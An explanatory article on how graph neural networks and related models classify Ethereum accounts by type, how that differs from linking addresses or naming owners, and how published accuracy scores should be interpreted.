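# Graph neural networks and the de-anonymization of Ethereum accounts: methods, privacy risks and defences

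## Pseudonymous accounts and the three meanings of de-anonymization

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain without a central operator. People use it to hold and send ether, its own currency, to trade other tokens, and to run small programs called smart contracts. Users don't have to give their names, and each account appears on the ledger under an address, a string of characters that serves as a pseudonym. But anyone can read every transaction an address has made, and researchers train machine-learning models on these records to learn more about accounts than their owners chose to disclose. Many of these models are graph neural networks (GNNs), which represent an account by combining its own features with those of the accounts it transacts with.

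The term "de-anonymization" usually covers three different tasks: inferring what kind of account an address is, inferring which addresses share an owner, and finding out who the owner is. A model can recognise every cryptocurrency exchange and still not help identify a person.

### Accounts and keys

A private key, which is a secret random number, controls an ordinary account. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the project's documentation, wallet software derives a public key from the private key, runs it through a one-way hash function, and puts "0x" before the last 20 bytes of the result to form the 42-character address. Nobody can feasibly work back from the address to the private key. Whoever holds the private key can sign transactions from the address. The network applies no other test of ownership, so no registration step could add a name to the ledger. Opening an account is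 free, and one person can open as many as they like.

Accounts of this kind are user accounts, or "externally owned accounts" in the technical literature. Contract accounts have addresses of the same format but no private key. They are controlled by program code, which runs only when a transaction triggers it. The difference matters when the ledger is analysed as a social network, because two users who trade through the same contract may have no other connection. However, the EIP-7702 upgrade lets the holder of a user account delegate it to contract code, so a data set that classifies accounts only by whether they carry code could now mistake such an account for a contract account.

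### What a transaction leaves behind

Only user accounts can start a transaction. The documentation page *Transactions* lists what the sender submits: the sending and receiving addresses, the amount, a counter that numbers the account's transactions, limits on the fee, a signature, and an optional data field. The transaction's time comes from the block that includes it. When the receiver is a contract, the first four bytes of the data field select the function to run, so an observer can often tell a token transfer from a loan or a swap.

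In a token transfer, the transaction's receiving address is usually the token's contract, and the address of the person who gets the tokens appears only in the data field. The documentation decodes one example, in which the data consist of a code for the function "transfer", then the recipient's address, then the amount. A graph drawn from the sender and receiver fields alone would connect the payer to the contract and omit the payee.

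Research data sets keep a subset of the ledger's data. *Behavior-aware Account De-anonymization on Ethereum Interaction Graph* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses eight fields: block number, time, sender, receiver, two flags for whether each side is a contract, the function called, and the amount. The data sets lack names, email addresses and internet addresses because the ledger never recorded them. A company that relays a user's requests to the network can see the user's internet address, as *The privacy roadmap for Ethereum* warns, but that information is stored in the company's own logs.

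Transaction records stay on the blockchain permanently. Each block contains a hash of the block before it, so changing an old transaction breaks every later block. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, which introduced the design, showed that a forger would have to redo the computing work for the altered block and all its successors, and then overtake the honest network. Ethereum now relies on validators who stake money instead of on computing power, but the effect is similar. Once the network has finalised a block, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it, by the documentation's estimate. Users also have no operator to ask for deletion, and thousands of machines hold copies.

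Account holders are also at risk from methods that do not exist yet, because past transactions stay public. Someone who works out in 2030 that two addresses share an owner also learns about that owner's payments from 2016. Ethereum's developers are considering built-in private transfers for an upcoming upgrade called Hegotá, but these would shield only the transfers made through them and would not hide earlier ones.

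### Why Ethereum users keep the same address

Bitcoin handles balances differently from Ethereum, with large consequences for privacy. A bitcoin balance is a collection of separate amounts, each received in an earlier transaction, and each must be spent whole. Someone who holds a single amount of 1.0 bitcoin and owes 0.3 must spend the full 1.0. The payee receives 0.3, and the remaining 0.7, less a fee, comes back as change. Wallet software commonly sends the change to a new address. Nakamoto recommended a new key pair for every transaction to stop observers from linking payments to a common owner.

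Ethereum works more like a bank account. The owner of 1.0 ether who pays 0.3 has 0.7 left, less the fee, at the same address, and must sign from that address again to spend the rest. In *Blockchain is Watching You*, Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020) conclude that the account model builds address reuse into the protocol, and they rank it below Bitcoin's model for privacy. The transaction counter weakens privacy further by linking all of an account's payments in one numbered sequence.

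That conclusion needs a small qualification, because people can switch to a new account. But a new account starts empty and needs ether to pay its first fee, and if the owner funds it from the old account, the transfer publicly links the two. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, a study of the privacy service Railgun by Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026), describes one way to avoid this: relayers, third parties who submit a withdrawal on a user's behalf for a fee, so that money can arrive at an address with no prior funds. Most people don't take such steps. Béres and colleagues observe that users of account-based currencies tend to use only a handful of addresses.

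Address reuse gives a model more data to learn from. A well-run Bitcoin wallet may use an address once to receive and once to spend, while an Ethereum address can accumulate years of counterparties, amounts and habits. A single node in the transaction graph, where accounts are nodes and transactions are edges, then amounts to a behavioural profile.

The same design takes away the best tool that Bitcoin analysts have. A Bitcoin transaction can draw on several addresses, each of which requires a signature from its own key, so whoever put the payment together presumably holds all the keys. Nakamoto recognised that this would reveal common ownership. Fröwis et al. (2020) show how the inference extends across transactions. If addresses A and B pay together in one transaction, and B and C pay together in another, then all three are attributed to the same actor, even though A and C never pay together.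 The rule can fail because some services deliberately combine the payments of unrelated people, but it has been reliable enough to support a commercial tracing industry.

An ordinary Ethereum transaction has exactly one sender, so it never contains a second paying address to put in the same cluster. In *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies*, Stütz, Stifter and colleagues (2026) point out that the account model has no direct analogue of the rule. They did find an indirect way to link some accounts. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the same type of key, and when people use one key on both networks, a cluster on Bitcoin carries over to Ethereum. The team counted 497,178 keys that occur on both. They also recovered about 226 million public keys from Ethereum user accounts that had sent transactions before April 2025, so this method applies to roughly one account in 450.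 Linking the others depends on weaker evidence, such as the hours when an account is active or the services it uses.

### One account, three questions

In an invented example, about 300 accounts send small amounts of ether to account 0x71c4…09be over three weeks in March. Most send ether only once. Every few days the receiving account's owner moves nearly the whole balance to another address.

*Account-type classification* infers what kind of account this is. A researcher collects accounts whose type is already known (exchanges, miners, and phishing accounts that collect money from tricked victims), trains a model on them, and applies the model to 0x71c4…09be. The account's pattern of many small one-off payments followed by quick emptying closely resembles phishing, so the model might label it "phishing", a category that includes thousands of other accounts.

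*Address linking* is the task of finding other addresses with the same owner. Suppose a second address, 0xd2f0…77a5, sends its transactions during the same evening hours, pays similar fees and deals with the same few services. A linking method puts it at the top of a list of candidates. If the match is right, an observer can combine the two addresses' transaction histories, but still doesn't know who owns the addresses.

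*Naming* attaches a real person or organisation to an address, which requires information from outside the ledger. In this example, the information comes from a personal website where Lena Novak, also invented, gives 0xd2f0…77a5 as her address and mentions that she is raising money for an animal shelter. The website connects her name to the second address directly, and to the first only through the link between the two addresses.

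The website also shows that the 300 payments were donations, so the phishing label was wrong, although the link and the name were right. The label could instead have been right and the link wrong, in which case the investigator would have blamed an innocent fundraiser for a real fraud. An accuracy figure for one task therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole chain, and someone who reads "phishing account, owner Lena Novak" in a file can't tell which of the three inferences was weak.

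### What the papers mean by "identity"

Much of the literature treats these tasks as one, at least in its titles. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Identity Inference on Blockchain using Graph Neural Network*, set the pattern for much later work. They extract the part of the transaction graph around each target account, called a transaction subgraph, and train a GNN to classify it as a whole. Earlier work had also used subgraphs; the new step was to train a single network to go from the raw subgraph to the final answer. The abstract describes mapping the subgraph to "account identity, achieving de-anonymization". In the Ethereum data, which came from a list of 1,660 phishing accounts and 1,700 others, the possible identities are "phishing" and "non-phishing". On a second blockchain, EOSIO, they are "bot" and "normal".

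*BlockGC* (2021) also uses the phrase "account identity inference". Zhou and colleagues are more careful in the body of their paper, where they separate "account identification", which assigns an account to a type, from "address clustering", which groups addresses by owner. They place their own GNN in the first category. They don't include naming as a task, although the paper's title contains "de-anonymization".

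The confusion persists in recent surveys. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) define deanonymization as finding the source of a transaction, meaning a real-world identity or a network identifier such as an internet address. A few lines later they list several GNN papers under that heading, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, which does not fit the definition because its output is an account type.

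Studies of address linking have a milder version of the problem. The subtitle of Béres and colleagues' paper includes "Deanonymizing Ethereum Users", but their algorithms return a ranked list of addresses that might share an owner with a given address. Huseynov and colleagues say unusually plainly that their methods connect addresses with some probability and do not identify the people behind them.

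The loose usage can reasonably be defended, because a platform that wants to warn its customers about a phishing account needs to know the account's type but not its owner's name. Zhou and colleagues present their work as an aid to risk assessment and market regulation. Béres and colleagues make a different argument, that an attack that never identifies the right address can still damage privacy by narrowing the set of candidates. Their argument requires a unit for measuring how much privacy is lost.

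### Anonymity sets and bits

An anonymity set is the group of addresses or people among whom an observer cannot tell which is the true one. Its size is easiest to handle as a logarithm. If all $N$ candidates are equally likely, the observer needs $\log_2 N$ more bits of information to identify the true one, where each bit halves the set.

Suppose 1,024 addresses could have made a certain payment. Since $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$, an observer needs 10 bits of information to identify the one that did. A clue about the time of day narrows the set to $128 = 2^7$ addresses, so the observer has gained 3 bits and still needs 7.

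Candidates are rarely equally likely, and the general formula allows for that. If candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$, the missing information is the Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

If one of the 128 remaining addresses has a probability of one half and the other 127 share the rest evenly, the entropy is about 4.5 bits. That is the same as for 22 or 23 equally likely candidates, although all 128 addresses remain possible. Even this figure somewhat overstates the owner's privacy, because an observer who guesses the most likely address will be right half the time.

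An attack's gain is the difference between the missing information before and after it. Béres and colleagues explain why the measure has to include the starting point. Narrowing a million candidates to ten gains the attacker about 16.6 bits, but an attacker who began with ten candidates and still has ten has learned nothing.

Railgun pools users' deposits so that a withdrawal could in principle come from any earlier deposit. Huseynov and colleagues looked for deposits and withdrawals whose amounts add up in ways that suggest a connection. This cut the anonymity of the median withdrawal by 3.42 bits, equivalent to shrinking the set of candidate deposits by a factor of almost 11. The method is a form of linking and does not reveal users' names.

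Singling out one of the 226 million keys that Stütz and colleagues collected takes nearly 28 bits, while a yes-or-no account-type label such as "phishing" supplies at most one bit on average. Several clues together can supply many more, but their bits add up only when the clues are independent. Clues on Ethereum often overlap. For example, two addresses that are active at the same hours tend to meet the same fee levels, so a match on fees adds less information than it would on its own.

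## How a graph neural network classifies an account

Account-type classification uses the transactions around an address to assign it a category such as "exchange" or "phishing". Before the neural network runs, researchers decide what counts as an edge, which numbers describe an account, and how much of the surrounding graph to include. The network can't recover anything they leave out. Ethident, the model that Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, follows these steps in an order that several later systems have kept.

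### Turning the ledger into a graph

The raw graph behind Ethident has a node for each user account and each contract, and a separate edge for each payment or contract call. Two users who pay each other daily for a year would have hundreds of edges between them. Zhou and colleagues therefore merge all payments from one user account to another into a single directed edge that records the number of payments and their total amount, but not their times.

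A model could mistake the invented fundraising account 0x71c4…09be for phishing. If its owner moved the balance out six times, the merged graph has about 300 incoming edges, most with a count of 1, and one outgoing edge with a count of 6 and a large total. The graph no longer shows that all the transfers happened within three weeks, or that the owner emptied the account every few days.

Contracts then leave the graph too, and become features, the numbers that describe an account. Shen and colleagues had ranked contracts by how heavily accounts called them and kept the top 14,885, and Ethident's data have the same number of features. Each user account $i$ gets a vector

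$$x_i = (t_1, t_2, \dots, t_F), \qquad F = 14{,}885,$$

where $t_j$ is the number of times the account has called contract $j$. Someone who has used one trading contract 12 times and no others has a 12 in one position and zeros everywhere else.

Counting contract calls as features instead of edges lets the model compare the habits of two strangers who use the same popular contract without making them near neighbours in the graph. However, the graph then omits the link between the payer and payee of a token payment, which only adds 1 to a feature. An account that only receives ether and passes it on, like the fundraiser's, has a feature vector of all zeros, so the model can infer things about it only from its edges and neighbours.

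### Why the model gets a subgraph

Zhou and colleagues used the first 10 million blocks, from 2015 to May 2020, which contain 309 million transactions and 175 million contract calls among 90 million user accounts and 16 million contracts. The simplest way to train a GNN, full-batch training, processes the whole graph at every step. With 14,885 features for each of 90 million accounts, the feature table alone would have 1.3 trillion entries and take up more than 5 terabytes, unless the software compressed the zeros. Nearly all of the computation would also go to unlabelled accounts, which the model can't learn from directly, because the team had labels for only 2,866 accounts.

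Each layer of a GNN passes features along one edge, so in a two-layer network an account three steps away cannot pass its features to the target. It therefore makes sense to cut out the target's neighbourhood, give the resulting subgraph the target's label, and train on many of these small graphs in batches.

Neighbourhoods still need a size limit, since an exchange may have millions of customers. Ethident's sampling rule starts from the target, $V_0 = \{v\}$, and repeats

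$$V_k = \bigcup_{u \in V_{k-1}} \mathrm{topK}(u),$$

where $\mathrm{topK}(u)$ is the set of the $K$ most important trading partners of account $u$. With $K = 20$ and two rounds, a subgraph can have at most $1 + 20 + 400 = 421$ accounts. The averages in the data sets were far lower, between 24 and 52.

"Most important" can mean the largest total amount, the most payments, or the largest average amount. For the fundraiser, the address that receives the emptied balance would probably be included under all three definitions. The remaining 19 places would go to the donors who gave the most in total, the few who gave repeatedly, or those with the largest average gift, depending on the definition. About 280 donors would be left out.

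The choice of ranking affects the results. Zhou and colleagues ran 22 method variants on all three versions of the data and counted which version each did best on. For mining pools, which combine many people's computing power and share the proceeds, 16 of the 22 did best with the average amount. They attribute this to the fairly stable average sums that miners in one pool earn. For exchanges, which deal repeatedly with the same clients, 11 did best with the number of payments. For phishing, 10 did best with the average amount, 7 with the number and 6 with the total amount (with one tie), which is weak support for their explanation that scammers demand fixed sums.

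It is now possible to process the whole graph, though. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening* (Korolev, 2026) describes a commercial screening system that computes an embedding for each of 835 million addresses on Ethereum and four other blockchains, in a graph with 15.8 billion edges. Training still relies on samples. Each batch has 2,048 addresses, with up to 25 neighbours for each address and up to 10 for each of those neighbours. Training took about 82 minutes on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, and producing all the embeddings took roughly two more hours on an identical machine.

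Korolev's method needs fewer computing resources partly because it uses 25 features instead of 14,885. Full-batch training with very wide feature vectors was infeasible in 2021, but researchers can avoid both. Subgraphs are still convenient for a team that wants to classify a few thousand accounts without processing an entire blockchain. Ready-made embeddings are more useful to a company that screens addresses all day, because it can look up an address and score it in a fraction of a second.

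### One convolution by hand

The GNN itself repeats a simple operation, called message passing: each account's numbers are replaced with a mixture of its own and its neighbours'. I²BGNN, the model of Shen and colleagues, uses the graph convolution, a standard version of this operation:

$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\!\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(l-1)}\,W^{(l-1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}, \qquad \tilde{A} = A + I .$$

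- $H^{(l-1)}$ is a table with one row per account, which holds the account's numbers before layer $l$. At the start it is the feature table, $H^{(0)} = X$.
- $A$ is the adjacency matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of the edge between accounts $i$ and $j$, or 0 if they never traded.
- $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding it gives every account a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that its own numbers stay in the mixture.
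- $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, the accounts' degrees. Dividing by their square roots stops very busy accounts from dominating.
- $W^{(l-1)}$ is a table of weights that training adjusts. It combines the old columns into new ones.
- $\sigma$ is an activation function, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0.

Suppose a target A has traded with B and C, and B and C have not traded with each other. Each account has a single feature, its number of contract calls: 0 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. All edges have weight 1, and so does $W$. With self-loops, A has degree 3 and the others have degree 2. Each neighbour's number is divided by the square root of the product of the two degrees:

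$$\begin{aligned}
A &: \quad \frac{0}{3} + \frac{4}{\sqrt{3\cdot 2}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{3\cdot 2}} \approx 2.45 \\
B &: \quad \frac{0}{\sqrt{2\cdot 3}} + \frac{4}{2} = 2 \\
C &: \quad \frac{0}{\sqrt{2\cdot 3}} + \frac{2}{2} = 1
\end{aligned}$$

A has never called a contract, but now has the largest number of the three because it trades with accounts that do.

The model classifies the subgraph using one vector that represents all its accounts. Max pooling produces this vector by taking the largest value in each column, which here is 2.45. A final layer turns the vector into a score for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If training had set the phishing score to the pooled value minus 2, and the other score to 0, the scores would be 0.45 and 0, and the probability of phishing would be $e^{0.45}/(e^{0.45}+1) \approx 0.61$. During training, the loss is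 the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is 0.49 if the account is a phishing account and 0.94 if it isn't, and the training procedure changes all the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

A second layer applies the same rule to the new numbers and gives 2.04 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C. C has never traded with B, but about 0.67 of C's 1.5 comes from B's four contract calls, by way of A.

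### I²BGNN: two layers and a maximum

The example fully describes I²BGNN (2021) except for its size. The real model has two convolution layers, each 128 numbers wide, followed by max pooling and a final layer. Shen and colleagues built one version with the total amount as the edge weight and another with the number of payments. In the second version, if A and B had traded nine times, A's value after one layer would be 3.86 instead of 2.45, because B's features would influence it much more.

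The model also ignores the direction of payments. The paper reports that it usually did better when the adjacency matrix was added to its transpose, so that money received and money sent count the same. This is odd for a phishing detector, because Zhou and colleagues describe phishing accounts as receiving many payments, making few, and having hardly any partners who both pay them and get paid by them. A plausible explanation is that in a directed graph the convolution gathers features from only one side of each payment, so the model loses half of an already sparse neighbourhood.

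Sparseness also seems to explain why I²BGNN did better on Ethereum with two-hop subgraphs, which had 80 accounts on average, than with one-hop subgraphs, which had 10. On the EOSIO blockchain, one-hop subgraphs already had 65 transaction edges on average, and adding the second hop made the results slightly worse.

### Ethident: attention and a second training task

In a graph convolution, the edge weights and degrees fix how much each neighbour contributes. Ethident (2022) learns this from the accounts' features instead, by a mechanism called attention. It first appends the two edge numbers to each neighbour's contract calls, so that the size and number of payments become part of the input. It then computes a score for each pair of accounts $i$ and $j$ and normalises the scores:

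$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\!\left(\Theta_n\,[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\right), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{x \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} e^{a_{ix}}} .$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two accounts' current vectors, $\|$ puts them end to end, $\Theta_n$ is a set of learned weights, and $N(i)$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours. LeakyReLU is a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. The $\alpha$ values for one account sum to 1. The account's new vector is the weighted mixture

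$$h_i' = \mathrm{ELU}\!\left(\alpha_{ii}\,\Theta_\alpha h_i + \sum_{j\in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}\,\Theta_\alpha h_j\right),$$

with a second set of learned weights $\Theta_\alpha$ and another smooth activation function, ELU.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose the network has learned scores of 1 for B and 0 for A and C. Then B gets 58% of the weight, and A and C get 21% each. With $\Theta_\alpha = 1$, A's new value is $0.58 \times 4 + 0.21 \times 2 \approx 2.73$.

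Zhou and colleagues also use attention for pooling. Max pooling produces a first summary of the subgraph, and a second set of scores then determines how much each account contributes to the final vector. This improved results slightly for three account types but made them slightly worse for mining pools.

Ethident's other innovation addresses the shortage of labels. The team had only 65 labelled mining pools. They added 65 accounts of other types and split the 130 subgraphs, one per account, equally between training, validation and testing. This left about 43 subgraphs for training, with thousands of features for each account in them, and a network can memorise a data set of that size.

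Contrastive training gives the network a second task that needs no labels. For every subgraph, the program makes two altered copies. It may delete each account or edge with a probability of 10%, set features to zero at the same rate, or use a version of the subgraph sampled by a different ranking. The network has to produce similar vectors for two copies of the same subgraph and different vectors for copies of different ones. For subgraph $i$ in a batch of $N$, the loss is

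$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_i^1,\,z_i^2)/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\cos(z_i^1,\,z_j^2)/\tau}},$$

where $z_i^1$ and $z_i^2$ are the vectors of the two copies, cos is their cosine similarity (1 if they point in the same direction), and the temperature $\tau = 0.2$ makes differences in similarity count for more. In a batch of three, with a similarity of 0.9 between matching copies and 0.3 and 0.1 with the others, the loss is about −2.7. If the matching copies had a similarity of only 0.5, it would be about −0.7, which is worse. The network trains on both tasks at once:

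$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ is the average of the $\mathcal{L}_i$.

The two tasks conflict slightly because the contrastive loss treats every other subgraph in the batch as different. It therefore pushes two phishing accounts apart, while the classification loss pulls them together. The small value of $\lambda$ limits this conflict. Zhou and colleagues found that deleting accounts or edges tended to help more than hiding features, but the best pair of alterations varied between data sets.

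### DBG4ETH: time and confidence

Neither model can use the order of events. Miao, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Know Your Account* (2024) that two accounts can have nearly the same merged graph but completely different histories. Their model DBG4ETH, which they presented at the ICDE database conference in 2025, analyses each account's subgraph twice.

One branch processes the whole merged graph, with attention and contrastive training much as in Ethident. The other divides the transactions into ten time slices. It rescales each transaction's time $t$ to

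$$T = \frac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}},$$

so that the first transaction is at 0 and the last at 1. The slices have no fixed length. For a fundraiser who is active for 21 days, each covers about two days, and the slices in which the owner empties the account would look different from the others. For an account with five years of history, each slice covers six months, and a frantic week would vanish inside one of them.

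Within each slice a graph convolution mixes the accounts' features, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) carries information forward to the next. The GRU keeps a running state $h$ and updates it by

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \left(\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1}\right),$$

where $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new state, $u_t$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. If the old value is 2, the proposal is 6 and the gate is 0.25, the new value is 3. At the end, the model adds up the ten slices with learned weights. A later system with time windows, from Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Your Account*, tracks accounts through privacy services and belongs to address linking.

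DBG4ETH also replaces the thousands of contract columns with 15 features. Five describe sending: the number of transactions, their total and average value, and the shortest and longest gap between them. Another five describe receiving in the same way. Four record total and average fees, and one counts contract calls. The fundraiser's vector of zeros would now reflect hundreds of small receipts and a handful of large withdrawals, but the features no longer record which contracts an account has used.

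The last addition is confidence calibration, because a classifier's probabilities are often too extreme. It may assign a 95% probability to each account in a group when only 80% of them are in the category. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this gap between predicted probability and actual frequency. One remedy, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's score by a constant before converting it to a probability. With a constant of 2, a score that would have given 88% gives 73%.

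The authors apply this and five other methods to each branch, and weight each method by how much it reduces the ECE. With only two methods, one lowering the error by 0.06 and the other by 0.02, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. Some methods increased the error, which the authors attribute to overfitting on small samples, and these got negative weights. LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees, then turns the two calibrated values into the final classification.

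Calibration is only valid for populations similar to the one in the data. Of the 2,430 subgraphs in DBG4ETH's phishing data set, 1,991 were positive examples. A predicted 90% probability of phishing that is well calibrated for this data set would be far too high for a randomly chosen Ethereum account.

### What newer designs put back

Attention is poor at capturing how many similar donors the fundraiser's account has. Its weights sum to 1, so it computes a kind of average, which is the same for 300 similar donors as for three. A graph convolution keeps some information about the number. If each donor has a feature value of 1 and no other partners, three donors give the target a value of 1.06 and 300 give it 12.2. But a top-20 sample would limit this value to 3.1, however many donors there were.

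In *Beyond Node Attributes*, Tran, Duong and colleagues (2026) tested how much these missing totals matter. They computed 12 statistics for each account. For each of four groups of edges (incoming and outgoing payments, and incoming and outgoing contract calls), they counted the edges, summed each of two numbers attached to them, and compressed the results with a logarithm. Three of the 12 statistics are always zero for user accounts, which have no code to call. The researchers added the statistics to the 14 features of a public phishing data set and trained six kinds of model with and without them, keeping everything else the same.

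All six models improved on each of 20 random divisions of the data, by 1 to 9 percentage points. Two GNNs that use averages, the graph attention network and GraphSAGE, were among the models that gained most. Korolev's system also uses GraphSAGE, although its features already include counts. The attention network's 9-point gain is probably too high, because before the team added anything, its version of that network did worse than the original publication reported.

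In a separate test with a random forest, a set of decision trees with no graph network, the sum over incoming payments accounted for most of the improvement. The benefit disappeared when the team shuffled the statistics among accounts, so it depended on each account having its own totals. Tran and colleagues caution that the data set's publishers never documented what the summed column contains. Still, researchers should check whether a complicated network has merely recovered a total before claiming that it has discovered a pattern of behaviour.

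Other teams have gone further and restored the individual transactions. Allen and colleagues describe BERT4ETH (2023) as a transformer pretrained on sequences of Ethereum transactions. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, uses attention between the items of a sequence rather than between neighbours in a graph. The literature review in *ETH-TraceBench* (2026) also covers newer systems in this line of work that combine the sequence with a graph.

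*KGBERT4Eth* (Jia, Tian and colleagues, 2025) represents each transaction as a short text with five fields: value, time, a flag for incoming or outgoing, and two fields about fees. The text leaves out addresses because their 40 hexadecimal characters have no meaning that a language model could use. A GNN separately processes a graph of who traded with whom, which covers about 500,000 accounts.

The two parts train together on tasks that need no labels. The transformer fills in hidden pieces of text, and the GNN distinguishes real connections from false ones. Most transactions look alike, so the transformer would learn little from filling in random pieces. Jia and colleagues instead hide the pieces most characteristic of an account, using BM25, a formula that search engines use to find distinctive words. *LMAE4Eth* (2025) also has a graph component called a masked autoencoder, which hides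 part of the account graph's data and learns to reconstruct it.

KGBERT4Eth uses its graph only for pretraining, and the finished model classifies an account from its transaction text alone. In testing, training without the graph lowered the score by only 1.6 points on the task the paper calls de-anonymization, so the text evidently carries most of the information. The text is limited to 512 tokens, or roughly 15 transactions. That limit covers the full history of about 70% of the accounts in the paper's data, but would cover only a twentieth of the fundraiser's.

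*UniDetect* (Miao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds each account's features from text written by a language model. The system takes the top ten partners by average payment over two hops, then ranks these accounts by how much money they moved, how many connections they have and how close they are to the target. It keeps the top ten and any accounts needed to connect them. A 4-billion-parameter language model writes a paragraph about each account's money flows, partners, timing and fees. A second step reduces each paragraph to one sentence with the evidence most relevant to fraud. Another program converts the texts into vectors, which a GNN uses as node features.

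Small subgraphs are used partly to save time. Compression cut the time needed to prepare an account from 40 seconds to 1.3 seconds and lowered accuracy by about one point. Miao and colleagues also found that larger subgraphs brought in more innocent accounts, which made a fraudulent account harder to distinguish. Zhou and colleagues had found instead that adding neighbours generally helped until the benefit levelled off, so the best size seems to depend on the features and the network.

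Written summaries can contain information that is not in the ledger. In UniDetect's published example, the first summary of a real account includes the claim that a 2022 Europol report had flagged it. No transaction field contains this information. A separate component learns during training to isolate such statements, and it isolated this one. But when the system is in use, the GNN still receives the original summary as one of its two inputs, along with the filtered sentence.

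### What goes in and what comes out

| Model | Input for one address | Output |
|---|---|---|
| I²BGNN, by Shen and colleagues | Two-hop subgraph, calls to 14,885 contracts, amount or number of payments | Phishing or not |
| Ethident, by Zhou and colleagues | Two-hop subgraph with up to 20 partners per account, calls to 14,885 contracts, amount and number of payments | Yes or no for one of four types: exchange, mining pool, token-sale wallet, phishing or hacking |
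| DBG4ETH, by Miao and colleagues | Two-hop subgraph as a whole and in ten time slices, 15 account features | Yes or no for one of six types: the four above, bridge between blockchains, decentralised finance |
| KGBERT4Eth, by Jia and colleagues | Up to 512 tokens of transaction text | Phishing or not, or one of four other types |
| UniDetect, by Miao and colleagues | Subgraph of about ten accounts with written summaries | Probability of fraud |
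| Screening system, by Korolev | Stored embedding, computed from 25 features and the surrounding graph | One score for financial crime and one for automated agents |

None of these models receives or returns a person's name, and a larger network would not change that, because a classifier can only assign categories from its training labels. To return "Lena Novak", it would need a category with that name and a set of addresses that somebody had already traced to her, which is most of the work of identifying her. One of KGBERT4Eth's categories is a name, "Synthetix", but it refers to a trading protocol and covers 524 accounts.

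UniDetect removes account identifiers and labels from the language model's input, in case the model's training data included people's labels for particular addresses. Korolev states that the screening system does not link addresses to people or combine them with identity data from outside the blockchain.

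## Which account types are recognised, and how often the models are wrong

In published tests, the best classifiers correctly label between 87% and more than 99% of accounts, depending on the model and account type. Most of these tests use small data sets in which about half the accounts are of the type being sought. On the real ledger, known phishing accounts made up about one in 36,000 user accounts in 2020. When accounts of the target type are that rare, a model that does very well on a balanced test can produce hundreds of false alarms for every correct one. The scores measure how well models identify account types, not how well anyone can link addresses or name their owners.

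### What the scores measure

Most papers report an F1 score, which combines two simpler figures. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to the type. Recall is the share of accounts of that type that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, $TP$ is the number of correct flags, $FP$ the number of false flags and $FN$ the number of missed accounts. Suppose a model flags 50 accounts, 45 of them correctly, and misses another 15. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.82. The harmonic mean always lies between the two figures that go into it.

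Zhou and colleagues report a variant called micro-F1, which adds up the counts for both labels before applying the formula. With only two labels, every mistake is a false positive for one and a false negative for the other, so micro-F1 equals accuracy. Ethident's score of 98 for phishing means that it labelled 98% of the test accounts correctly. Half of those accounts were phishing accounts, so random guessing would have scored about 50.

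### Scores by account type

The labels in both main studies come largely from Etherscan, a website that lets people browse the ledger and publicly labels some accounts. The researchers built a separate yes-or-no test for each account type. The table gives the scores in percent. For Ethident, it shows the best result from three ways of choosing the neighbours in a subgraph.

| Account type | Labelled accounts, Ethident | Ethident | 16 hand-made features | Labelled accounts, DBG4ETH | DBG4ETH |
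|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing or hacking | 2,535 | 98.0 | 90.5 | 1,991 | 98.4 |
| Token-sale wallet | 73 | 94.1 | 79.5 | 155 | 97.2 |
| Exchange | 193 | 93.6 | 91.3 | 231 | 99.5 |
| Mining pool | 65 | 87.0 | 82.2 | 56 | 97.6 |
| Bridge between blockchains | – | – | – | 105 | 99.3 |
| Decentralised finance | – | – | – | 105 | 99.3 |

The column for hand-made features shows what Zhou and colleagues achieved without a graph network. They computed 16 totals and averages for each account, such as the number of payments it received, and gave them to standard classifiers. On exchanges, this method scored 2.3 points below the graph network Ethident, a difference of about three accounts in a test set of 129. On token-sale wallets, it scored 15 points below. The benefit of using a graph network evidently depends on the account type.

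The mining result is the least certain. The test set had only about 43 subgraphs, so a single account changed the score by 2.3 points. The team repeated the test with different splits, which reduces the effect of a lucky split but doesn't add any mining pools. *BlockGC*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used the same 65 pools and reported 93% for its own model, six points more than its successor Ethident. *BlockGC* also reported about 90% for I²BGNN on mining, whereas the Ethident paper reported between 80% and 84%. The *BlockGC* subgraphs were three to four times as large, and the description of the test suggests that the team trained on two thirds of the accounts instead of one third. Either difference could explain the gap, so a few points between two published scores don't establish that one model is better.

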